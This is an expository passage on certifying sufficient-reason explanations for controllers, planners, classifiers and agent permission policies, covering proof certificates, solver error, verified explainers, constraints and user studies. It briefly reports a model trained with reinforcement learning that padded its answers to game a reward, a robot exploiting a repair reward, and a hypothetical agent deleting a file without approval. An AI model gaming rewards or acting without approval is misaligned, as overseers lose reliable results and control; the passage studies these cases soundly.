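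Pseudo-Boolean solvers work with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and their logs consist of steps such as adding two inequalities or dividing one and rounding up. The argument about the three sensors is a proof of this kind. Arguments that depend on counting are often much shorter in this form than as a list of clauses.

For neural networks, the proof can follow the verifier's case splits. Suppose a network brakes when its score is positive. With the reason held fixed, the score is 3 − max(0, 2x − 1), where x is a free input between 0 and 1. A counterexample would need a score of at most 0, and the ReLU has two cases:

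- If it outputs 0, the score is 3, which is not at most 0.
- If it outputs 2x − 1, the score is 4 − 2x, so a counterexample needs 4 − 2x ≤ 0. We also know that x ≤ 1, or 2x − 2 ≤ 0 after doubling. Adding the two inequalities gives 2 ≤ 0, which is false.

The certificate lists the split and, for each case, the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them (here 1 and 2 in the second case). Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. The verifier may have needed hours to find the right splits, but the checker only multiplies and adds. Marabou, the verifier that Bassan and colleagues used for neural controllers, has been able to write such proofs since 2022.

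All these proofs are about the constraints the explainer produced. If those constraints misdescribe the policy, a proof can be valid even though the reason is insufficient. The checker must therefore build the constraints itself or compare them with the policy. Counterexamples avoid this problem because the checker can run the policy on them.

### Certificates for runs

For a finite run, an automaton can provide a short proof. Take the two-step battery run and the reason {low at step 1}. The certificate lists the states the automaton could be in:

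- before the run: "clear";
- after step 0: "clear" or "owing";
- after step 1: "owing" or "broken".

The checker confirms that every move the reason allows leads from one list into the next, and that the last list contains no accepting state. The check doesn't depend on how the tool found the lists.

For infinite runs, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe reduce the sufficiency test to ordinary LTL model checking, so a certificate for LTL model checking can also prove sufficiency. In their arbiter example, "user 1 requests at step 0" guarantees that user 2 never gets access. The proof uses the condition "user 1 has already made a request", which stays true once it becomes true. The checker confirms that this condition is true after step 0, that no input can make it false, and that user 2 gets no access at step 0 or while the condition is true.

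If the effect is that something keeps happening, the proof also needs a countdown. Suppose user 1 requests access at every step and the proposed reason for "user 1 gets access infinitely often" consists of the requests at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. The certificate assigns each step the number of steps until the next fixed request: 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, and so on. The checker confirms that this number falls at every step where user 1 gets no access. Because the number can't fall forever, user 1 always gets access again. In general, the countdown needs a value for each combination of the controller's state, the automaton's state and the position in the repeating pattern. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and so can the certificate.

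A counterexample may also be infinite, but it can be written as a prefix followed by a loop. For example, user 1's requests at steps 0 and 1 do not guarantee infinitely many grants. The counterexample is:

- prefix: user 1 requests, user 1 requests;
- loop: nobody requests.

The checker runs the arbiter through the prefix and once around the loop. The arbiter is then in the same internal state as before the loop, so the run repeats from there and user 1 never gets access again. Another controller might need several passes before a state recurs, but one eventually must because the controller has finitely many states. If any counterexample exists for a periodic run and a periodic reason, one of this form exists. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe note that checking whether such a run breaks an LTL formula takes polynomial time.

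When the reason is infinite, a list of counterexamples is no longer enough to prove minimality. If nobody ever requests access, the minimal reason for "user 2 never gets access" is that user 2 makes no request at any step. The counterexample for step n is the run in which user 2 makes a single request, at step n. The certificate has to prove that, for every n, user 2 gets access in that run. Here the proof is easy because the arbiter stays in the same state until someone makes a request.

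### What the planning and temporal explainers deliver

As of October 2026, no published explainer for planners or temporal specifications seems to produce a full certificate. Selvey and colleagues don't describe one for their planning explainer, nor do Frenkel and Rutman Moshe for their prototype.

For planners, most of the parts needed for an independent check already exist. The theorem of Selvey and colleagues splits the claim that a reason is sufficient into one claim per action. A certificate for Yvette's trip would therefore contain five short proofs, one for each step, and four alternative starting states, one for each fact in the reason. For the longest Gripper plan, the checker would have to check 41 proofs, each about a single copy of the network. The solver only approximates the curved activation function of ASNets, so the certificate would also need a proven limit on the approximation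 error.

### Numerical error in the ASNet experiments

The 2023 experiments show why a solver's answer alone may not be enough. Gurobi calculates with rounded numbers and accepts solutions that violate constraints slightly. Selvey and colleagues set strict tolerances of 10⁻⁹ for how far an integer variable could be from a whole number and 10⁻⁶ for the error in approximating functions. Even so, some solver calls violated a constraint by more than 0.5, which is half the difference between false (0) and true (1) for the variables that describe the planning state.

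The researchers excluded the eight Blocksworld problems and two Parking problems in which this happened. That is about one in eight of the Blocksworld problems the policy solved and one in six of the Parking problems it solved. A problem with a violation of 0.4 would have stayed in the results.

This filter can detect errors only when the solver returns a solution. If the solver reports a false counterexample, the program keeps a fact it could have dropped, so the reason may be too long but is still sufficient. Running the policy on the supposed counterexample would reveal the error. It is worse if the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, because the program then drops a fact that matters and the guarantee is lost. The filter can't detect this error because there is no solution whose violation it could measure.

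A proof would expose this second error. The solver could still use rounded numbers to search for multipliers, but the checker would add up the constraints using exact fractions. If rounding had caused the solver to reach a wrong answer, the sum would not be a contradiction, and the checker would reject the certificate.

### Explainers proved correct in advance

A developer can instead prove that the explainer is correct for every input. Researchers have done this for monotonic classifiers, in which raising an input never lowers the predicted class. The braking controller is monotonic if we count "true" as higher than "false" and braking as higher than not braking.

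*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) introduced algorithms that explain monotonic classifiers without a solver, in time linear in the classifier's running time. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes, the algorithm keeps two versions of the input. To free a feature, it sets that feature to its lowest value in one version and its highest in the other. If both versions still get the original class, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm restores its original value. Every input that agrees with the reason lies between the two versions, so a monotonic classifier must give it the same class.

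On the car with all three inputs true, the upper version never changes. The lower version changes as follows:

| Input freed | Lower version | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | no obstacle, wet, fast | brake | stays free |
| wet | no obstacle, dry, fast | do not brake | restore |
| fast | no obstacle, wet, slow | do not brake | restore |

The reason is {wet, fast}. Running the controller twice, once on each final version of the input, proves that this reason is sufficient. Two runs would be enough even with forty inputs. But the user has to know that the classifier is monotonic, and few neural policies are.

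Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, proved these algorithms correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, the stable classifiers. They extracted a program from the proofs, used it to compute explanations, and reported that the approach scales.

Later work has extended this in two directions. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) covers enumerating explanations rather than computing just one, again for monotonic classifiers. *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, a GitHub project by rozlynd, applies the same method to random forests. It is a work in progress, according to its page, and currently explains only a forest written into its source code.

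A proof of this kind covers the explainer's algorithm but not any outside solver it calls. An explainer for neural networks would therefore also need a verified solver, or would have to check a certificate for each of the solver's answers.

### Agreeing on what to check

A checker and an explainer must also use the same definition of an explanation. Marques-Silva cites a case study he co-wrote on PyXAI as evidence that published explainers can have bugs. PyXAI's developers replied on the website of CRIL, a French research laboratory, that using the right definitions considerably changes the case study's findings.

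The critics give the example of a random forest with two inputs, a number A and a true-or-false value B. It returns "positive" if A is above 5 and at most 30, or if A is above 5 and B is false. For A = 25 and B false, PyXAI finds the minimal reasons "A is above 5 and at most 30" and "A is above 5 and B is false". By the critics' definition, the only minimal reason is "A = 25".

Each side is right under its own definition. In PyXAI, a reason consists of conditions that the forest tests, such as "A is above 5". For the critics, it consists of inputs fixed at their actual values, as in the definition used for the braking car. Once A is fixed at 25, the class is positive whatever B is, so B is redundant. But if we know only that A is above 5, A could be 40, in which case the class depends on B. A checker built for one definition would reject answers that are correct under the other, so a certificate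 must specify what its elements are and which values they allow.

### Language models as explainers

With an exact checker, the explainer can be as unreliable as a language model. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tested this in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) on decisions about what AI agents may do. Their policy, GlassGate, applies nine rules to ten features to decide whether to allow a request. In one example, an agent requests permission to send an email to a public website's domain, attaching a file that contains credentials. GlassGate blocks the request, and the only minimal reason is the combination of the tool (email), the target domain and the presence of credentials.

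There are only 124,416 possible requests, so instead of relying on a proof, a program can check whether a set of feature values is sufficient by running the policy on every request that has those values. Minimal reasons for blocking a request contain two or three features, while those for allowing one contain three to six because they have to rule out all eight blocking rules.

The language model is given a request and the decision but not the policy. In each of its 30 turns, it can query the decision on an altered request, check whether a set of features is sufficient, or give its final answer. The deletion algorithm needs only ten sufficiency checks to find a minimal reason every time.

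Without further help, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a minimal reason for 58 per cent of 120 requests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for 16 per cent. Flash-Lite's answers were sufficient 94 per cent of the time, so its main fault was listing too many features. With an added instruction to remove any unneeded feature, Haiku's score for minimal reasons rose to 75 per cent and Flash-Lite's to 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 50 per cent, mostly because it often replied in the wrong format. Claude Opus 5 was right on all 21 requests it answered, but it refused the rest, and those 21 were easier than average.

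The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on worked examples. Some versions learned from runs of the deletion algorithm, and another from successful attempts by Opus and Sonnet. They then tested these versions on GlassGate and on three public policies that the models had never seen:

| Explainer | GlassGate: minimal | GlassGate: sufficient | Public policies: minimal | Public policies: sufficient |
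|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2,000 algorithm runs | 92% | 98% | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen, 148 algorithm runs | 69% | 100% | 40% | 98% |
| Qwen, 148 runs by Opus and Sonnet | 53% | 78% | 50% | 77% |
| Haiku 4.5, not trained on the task | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

All four had the extra instruction. The results cover 64 requests for GlassGate and 47 or 48 for the public policies.

The versions taught by the algorithm kept giving sufficient reasons for the new policies, but fewer than half of their answers were minimal. They had learned a fixed routine of ten checks, one for each GlassGate feature, and still made ten checks on a policy with only three features. A version trained only on public policies found minimal reasons for 92 per cent of requests under those policies but for only 28 per cent under GlassGate.

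Arunkumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the exact checker. Their first reward overweighted sufficiency, and the model learned to pad its answers with extra features. A corrected reward raised the share of minimal answers on new requests only from 53 to 56 per cent, which could easily be chance. In a second run with the same reward, starting from another copy of the model, the share fell to 6 per cent. An exact checker can therefore be used to identify wrong answers, but training a model with it may not improve the model's answers.

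If the model's answer is sufficient but too long, a program can easily shorten it by running the deletion algorithm on the listed features. If the answer is insufficient, the program has to start again from the full set of features. A program that can do this can also find a reason without the model, so the model adds only the two to four sentences it writes for the audit log. The study scored only the list of features, so those sentences could still misstate a reason that had passed every check.

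## What does the guarantee leave out?

A certificate can prove that {wet, fast} guarantees braking, but only for one controller as someone encoded it, and only in the cases that person chose to include. The proof doesn't show that the wet road caused the braking, or that the car should have braked.

### Cases that cannot occur

The definition used so far counts every combination of inputs, including those that never arise. Suppose doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. A program that tests all combinations might return "drug A and not drug B" as a reason, because its counterexample to "drug A" alone is a patient who takes both. No such patient exists, so "drug A" would have been enough. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, use this example to motivate a narrower definition. If C is the set of possible cases, E is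 a sufficient reason for f(v) if

for every x in C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then f(x) = f(v).

To explain why a true-or-false classifier f answered "yes", a program can run the existing algorithms on "κ → f" instead of f, where the formula κ describes the possible cases. Every impossible case then counts as a "yes", so it can't be a counterexample. Using "κ and f" would turn every impossible case into a counterexample and make the reasons longer.

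In another example, a company's classifier shortlists graduates by the courses they took. It picks a graduate who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. If every combination of courses is counted, the reason must include all three facts. But the school admits students to the artificial intelligence course only if they have taken probability, so "artificial intelligence, no logic" is enough.

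A constraint never makes the shortest reason longer. It only removes cases, so any set that was sufficient before is still sufficient, and the program may be able to shrink it further. (For sequences of actions, the step-by-step method of Selvey and colleagues can lose some of this benefit.)

Someone has to supply the constraints. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts them from data. Its program treats one feature as the class to predict and looks for short rules that predict the feature's value without error in the data. In a data set about incomes, it finds that every husband is married. A classifier predicts a high income for a married salesman, and without this rule the only minimal reason consists of his education, occupation, marital status and relationship ("husband"). The rule makes his marital status unnecessary,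 because "husband" already implies it.

The rule also improves contrastive explanations. Without it, changing only the man's marital status would reverse the prediction, but it would make him an unmarried husband. The rule also means that heuristic tools such as LIME, SHAP and anchors are no longer penalized for failing on people who can't exist. Yu and colleagues report that this can significantly improve the tools' estimated correctness.

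Adding a false constraint can invalidate the guarantee, whereas leaving out a true one only makes reasons longer. Suppose a limiter keeps the car slow on wet roads, and the engineers add the constraint "never both wet and fast". A slow car on a wet, clear road doesn't brake. Without the constraint, a minimal reason is that there is no obstacle and the car is not fast. With it, "no obstacle" alone is enough, because the car brakes on a clear road only when it is fast and the road is wet. If the limiter fails, the car may brake with no obstacle ahead, so the shorter reason is wrong. Constraints that contradict each other are worse because they leave no possible cases. No test can then find a counterexample, and the program returns the empty set as the reason for every decision.

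Rules extracted from data carry this risk because a rule can fit the data by accident. For example, in the six rows that Yu and colleagues use as an illustration, everyone who works in sales is married. Their program therefore also reports which rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can reject the bad ones. Users can also write the constraints themselves. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that accepts them as linear equations and inequalities, but the tool reasons only about decision trees.

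### Sensors, models and the world

In the reason {obstacle}, the element is a sensor reading. The reading guarantees braking, but an actual obstacle doesn't, because the sensor might miss it.

For a sequence of actions, the guarantee also depends on the model of what the actions do. Yvette's four facts guarantee that she drives to the cash machine, withdraws cash and drives to the toll gate, but the model assumes that a withdrawal always works. If the machine is empty, she still has no cash, so under her policy she tries again instead of driving on. The sequence is then different even though all four facts were true.

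The engineers could add to the model the possibility that the machine is out of money. The reason would then have to include a fifth fact, that the machine has money. This makes a hidden assumption part of the explanation, but it only works for failures that somebody thought of. Selvey and colleagues suggest extending their method to models that a neural network has learned from data. The guarantee would then hold for the learned model, even where that model is wrong.

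The policy being analysed may also be an approximation of the original. State and colleagues allow a decision tree to replace a model that is too complex to analyse. They point out that the tree must imitate the model closely, since anything proved about the tree holds for the model only where the two agree.

Real-valued readings raise a further problem, because the definition fixes them at their exact values. *REASONX* gives the example of a tree that classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. The room is at −10 and the heater adds 20. Neither number alone guarantees the answer, so the only sufficient reason fixes both and covers exactly one pair of values. If the thermometer is off by half a degree, the reason no longer applies, although the water is still liquid. The tree's own rule, that the sum lies between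 0 and 100, would cover this case.

### Nearby cases and likely cases

Many recent results for neural networks hold only while each input outside the reason stays within ε of its actual value, and the choice of ε can change the reason completely.

Suppose an automatic brake acts when twice the speed is greater than the distance to the car ahead. It reads a speed of 20 and a distance of 30, and since 40 is greater than 30, it brakes.

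| Free inputs may move by | Worst case with both free | Minimal reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 against 32, brakes | the empty set |
| 5 | 30 against 35, does not brake | speed |
| any amount (0 to 100) | 0 against 100, does not brake | speed and distance |

In the second row, keeping the speed fixed gives 40 against 35 in the worst case, so the brake still acts. Keeping the distance fixed instead can give 30 against 30, which isn't enough to trigger the brake.

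A reason of this kind may be short only because ε is small. The empty set in the first row shows that no error of up to 2 in either reading can stop the braking, but not that speed and distance are irrelevant. This is useful to know if the sensors are that accurate. The second row doesn't guarantee this for the speed sensor, because the reason fixes its reading at exactly 20.

True-or-false facts have no nearby values, so planning states would need a limit on how many facts may change instead of ε. When all three inputs of the braking car are true, changing any one of them leaves the car braking, so the empty set is a sufficient reason under a limit of one change. If up to two inputs may change, the minimal reasons are again {obstacle} and {wet, fast}.

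Another way to get shorter reasons is to accept a set if it preserves the decision with high probability, say 95 per cent. Anchors do this. The user gives up certainty, and the result also depends on how likely each case is, whereas a strict reason depends only on which cases are possible. In the earlier example, {wet} preserved the decision to brake 99 per cent of the time because nearly all cars were fast. If only 10 per cent were fast, the figure would fall to 55 per cent with the same controller.

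Probabilistic reasons are also not monotonic, so adding a fact to a set can make the decision less likely. Suppose the car is fast, the road is dry and there is an obstacle, and treat all eight combinations of inputs as equally likely. The car brakes in 62.5 per cent of cases with nothing fixed, but in only 50 per cent with "dry" fixed.

This means the deletion algorithm can return more facts than it needs to. If the threshold is 60 per cent and the program tries removing "obstacle" first, it finds that the other two facts give only 50 per cent, so it keeps "obstacle". It then drops the other two and returns {obstacle}, even though the empty set would have passed. The test also becomes harder, because the program has to estimate how common counterexamples are instead of finding one.

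### When one reason hides another

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan if the applicant's income is low or the postcode is on a list, and both are true of one applicant. Each fact is a minimal reason by itself. An explanation program that tries deleting the postcode first will drop it and report only the income. An auditor looking for discrimination by postcode would see nothing wrong, and the bank could choose the deletion order to hide the postcode rule.

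Trying the suspicious input last helps in this example, but it isn't reliable. Suppose all three of the car's inputs are true and we want to know whether "wet" belongs to any minimal reason. If we try "fast", then "obstacle", then "wet", the program drops "fast", keeps "obstacle" and drops "wet". It never finds {wet, fast} because it removed "fast" before trying "wet".

Listing every minimal reason would solve this problem, but the list can be long. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise whether X has won a game of noughts and crosses. On one board, X has the top row and O has the two bottom corners. If every combination of inputs is allowed, the tree's decision has 8 minimal reasons. The number rises to 11 if no square can hold both marks, and to 46 if the players must also take turns. Constraints can add many new reasons, though they never make the shortest one longer.

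A person would explain the win by pointing to the top row. One of the 46 reasons includes no X, only the facts that the centre, the square to its right and the square below it are empty and that O has the bottom right corner. If the game is over, these facts show that X won. Every line through that corner contains one of the empty squares, so O could win only with three marks elsewhere, and X would then have had too few turns. The game can't be a draw because the board isn't full. The reason is correct and minimal, but few people would find it helpful.

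Choosing among reasons requires a preference, and sensible preferences can conflict. Gorji and Rubin trained another tree on records of patients with head injuries. Its prediction of a good outcome for one patient has two different minimal reasons:

- The patient is in age group 1, with motor score 5 and pupil category 1.
- The patient is not in age group 6 or 7, with the same motor score and pupil category.

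The first reason is shorter, with three conditions instead of four, but the second covers more patients because it applies to five age groups. Without constraints, dropping a condition always makes a reason cover more cases. Here, the shorter reason covers fewer patients because of the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one age group. Gorji and Rubin return both because they see no ground for choosing between them without further assumptions about what the user wants.

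If a user does have a preference, the hitting-set search can follow it. Each input gets a positive weight, and the program looks for the hitting set with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest one. An auditor could give the postcode a low weight and the income a high one, and the program would return {postcode}.

### Two rock-throwers and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe take this example from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose theory of actual causality defines what counts as a cause of a particular event.

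The bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws, so there are two minimal sufficient reasons, {Suzy throws} and {Billy throws}. Most people would say only Suzy broke the bottle. Asking what would have happened without her throw doesn't support this judgement, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead.

Halpern and Pearl solve the problem by including in their model whether each rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit first. In the simplest version of their definition, a fact is a cause if changing it would change the outcome while some other facts stay as they actually were. Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, whatever else we hold fixed.

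A sufficient reason can't make this distinction because it depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs, and the two throws are identical in that respect. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe recommend actual causes for deciding who is to blame, and sufficient reasons for finding out what would produce the same outcome again. Someone who wants to save the bottle needs a contrastive explanation, which here is that both people must refrain from throwing.

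The October 2026 preprint compares temporal sufficient reasons with the results of two tools for actual causality. CATS checks whether a proposed property of the inputs is the cause of an effect on a given run, and CORP computes the cause. In the main comparison with CATS, the preprint's prototype accepted all seven proposed properties as sufficient reasons, while CATS rejected two of them as causes. The appendix extends the comparison to eleven properties, and CATS rejects the same two.

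Frenkel and Rutman Moshe attribute such differences to the two definitions, and the preprint's other results suggest what happened in each case:

| Benchmark | Property that CATS rejected | Weakest temporal reason | Cause according to CORP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter_spu | user 1 eventually requests | true of every run | true of every run |
| Ex1_mod | i₁ at step 0; then, from step 2, no i₂ until i₁ comes without i₂ | the same property | i₁ at step 0; i₁ without i₂ at step 2 |

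In Arbiter_spu, the effect is that user 1 eventually gets access. The prototype reports the empty set as a minimal reason, which means that the effect occurs on every run. Any property of the run is therefore a sufficient reason for it. The request made no difference, so CATS is right to reject it as a cause.

In Ex1_mod, the rejected property is too broad to be a cause because it covers every way the inputs could have led to the effect, including ways that take longer. CORP's cause describes only what happened on this run. The minimal set of events for this benchmark consists of i₁ at step 0 and both inputs at step 2, which are exactly the inputs in CORP's answer. A set of events can therefore be closer to the cause than the weakest temporal reason, because the events have to come from the run.

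The results also contain two oddities. In the benchmark Ex8_mod, CATS accepts "a at step 0 or step 1" as the cause, while CORP returns only "a at step 0", and the preprint doesn't explain the difference. In Arbiter_sim, the single event "user 1 requests at step 1" is sufficient, but the prototype's weakest temporal reason adds that nobody requests at step 0, which a weakest reason shouldn't need. A likely explanation is that the benchmark doesn't allow requests at step 0, and the construction joins that constraint to the reason with "and", which is the mistake Gorji and Rubin warn about.

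In the main comparison, the prototype took about 0.4 seconds per property and CATS took between 0.5 and 20 seconds. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe don't claim this shows the prototype is better, since sufficient reasons are much easier to check than causes.

### A guaranteed decision can be wrong

The braking rule ignores traffic lights. If a fast car on a dry, clear road approaches a red light, it drives through without braking, and {obstacle, wet}, with both false, is a minimal sufficient reason for not braking. A certificate for this reason would pass every check.

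Wrong decisions have sufficient reasons just as right ones do. The decision tree for head injuries was correct for 76 per cent of the patients in the test set. Each of its wrong predictions also has at least one minimal reason that guarantees it.

This can be an advantage when people already know that a decision is wrong, because a sufficient reason shows which other situations have the same fault. From the reason {obstacle, wet}, the engineers learn that the car will ignore a red light at any speed on every dry, clear road. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe suggest using sufficient reasons this way when a model checker finds a run that breaks a specification. The reason describes other runs that would also break it, which can help with the repair.

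If nobody knows whether the decision is wrong, it has to be compared with a requirement. The methods for temporal specifications make this comparison, but they can't be used to check whether the requirement is what people wanted.

The same applies to rewards. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can earn rewards by reaching various goals and can stop for repairs. In one version each repair earns 2 points, so the robot keeps returning for repairs. A proof that its next action is best would be correct, because that action does earn the most points. The paper's causal analysis gives a clue that something is wrong. When each repair loses the robot a point, the rewards at goals 1 and 3 both help cause it to turn left. When repairs earn points, only the reward at goal 3 does, since the robot will never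 visit goal 1. But a person still has to notice that goal 1 is missing and decide that the robot ought to go there.

### What people make of the explanations

Researchers usually judge sufficient reasons by their size. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness, though they note that interpretability is subjective. Neither Selvey and colleagues nor Frenkel and Rutman Moshe tested their explanations on users. The earliest evidence from users is the 2009 study of course recommendations by Khan and colleagues.

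Nashed and colleagues later included Khan's method in a larger study. They showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three short clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After an action such as a lane change, each participant ranked seven explanations. All seven had the form "The car did this because ...", and each came from a different method. Four were causal explanations, based on Halpern and Pearl's definitions, and three came from older methods. The ranking was:

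| Place | Method | What the explanation mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | causal | facts about the present state |
| 1–2 (tied) | causal | the value of future states |
| 3 | Elizalde and colleagues | facts about the present state |
| 4–5 (tied) | causal | rewards |
| 4–5 (tied) | causal | probabilities of what happens next |
| 6 | Khan and colleagues | rewards |
| 7 | Wang and colleagues | probabilities of what happens next |

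Khan's method is the only one of the seven designed to give sufficient reasons, and it came sixth. This is weak evidence against sufficient reasons in general. Participants liked explanations about rewards less than those about the present state, whichever method produced them, and Khan's method can only mention rewards. The study didn't include sufficient reasons made up of facts about the present state, the kind Selvey and colleagues compute. Given the ranking, people might like these better than Khan's.

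The study also gives reason to doubt that shorter explanations are better. One older method produced the explanation that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Nashed and colleagues think people preferred the causal explanations because they were consistently relevant. The preferences didn't vary with age, gender or how often the participants drove. However, the study measured only which explanations participants liked, not whether they could use the explanations to predict what the car would do next or to notice that it had made a mistake.

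State and colleagues cite studies in which decision rules, a similar form of explanation, proved effective for developers and for people who work in the field where the model is used. Like a sufficient reason, a decision rule lists conditions that lead to a decision, but it can give a range of values, as in the rule about the cup of water.

An explanation can also be useless because the person who needs it can't see the relevant facts. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) compares two hiring systems. In each round, the recruiter secretly chooses a preferred job and gender, and the applicant gets an offer if both match. Suppose a woman applies for an IT job while the recruiter wants a woman for sales. A sufficient reason for the rejection is that she applied for IT and the recruiter wanted someone for sales.

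One system shows applicants the recruiter's preferences after the decision, and the other never does. Applicants have the same control over the outcome in both, but the woman can learn that applying for the sales job would have got her an offer only in the first. Finkbeiner and Siber write such requirements in a logic with operators for time, for knowledge and for what would have happened otherwise. They prove that a program can check these requirements on any system with finitely many states. They also stress that no single definition of explainability is right for every situation.

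### Language-model agents

None of the methods described so far has produced a sufficient reason for a choice made by a language-model agent. Arunkumar and colleagues' work on GlassGate comes closest, but its minimal reasons explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an agent's request, not why the agent made it.

One could apply the definition to a language model by treating each piece of text in the prompt as an input. But a prompt of 1,000 pieces, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible versions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a reason that held for every version would probably have to fix most of the prompt. Excluding the gibberish would require a constraint that describes sensible text, and nobody has a formula for that. The solver would also have to handle a network far larger than those in the experiments with exact verifiers, and the model may choose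 its words partly at random.

An agent's log is easier to explain because the methods for finite runs already apply to it. For example, "the agent deleted the file at step 12" and "nobody had approved the deletion by then" could be enough to prove a breach, but they wouldn't explain why the model decided to delete the file.
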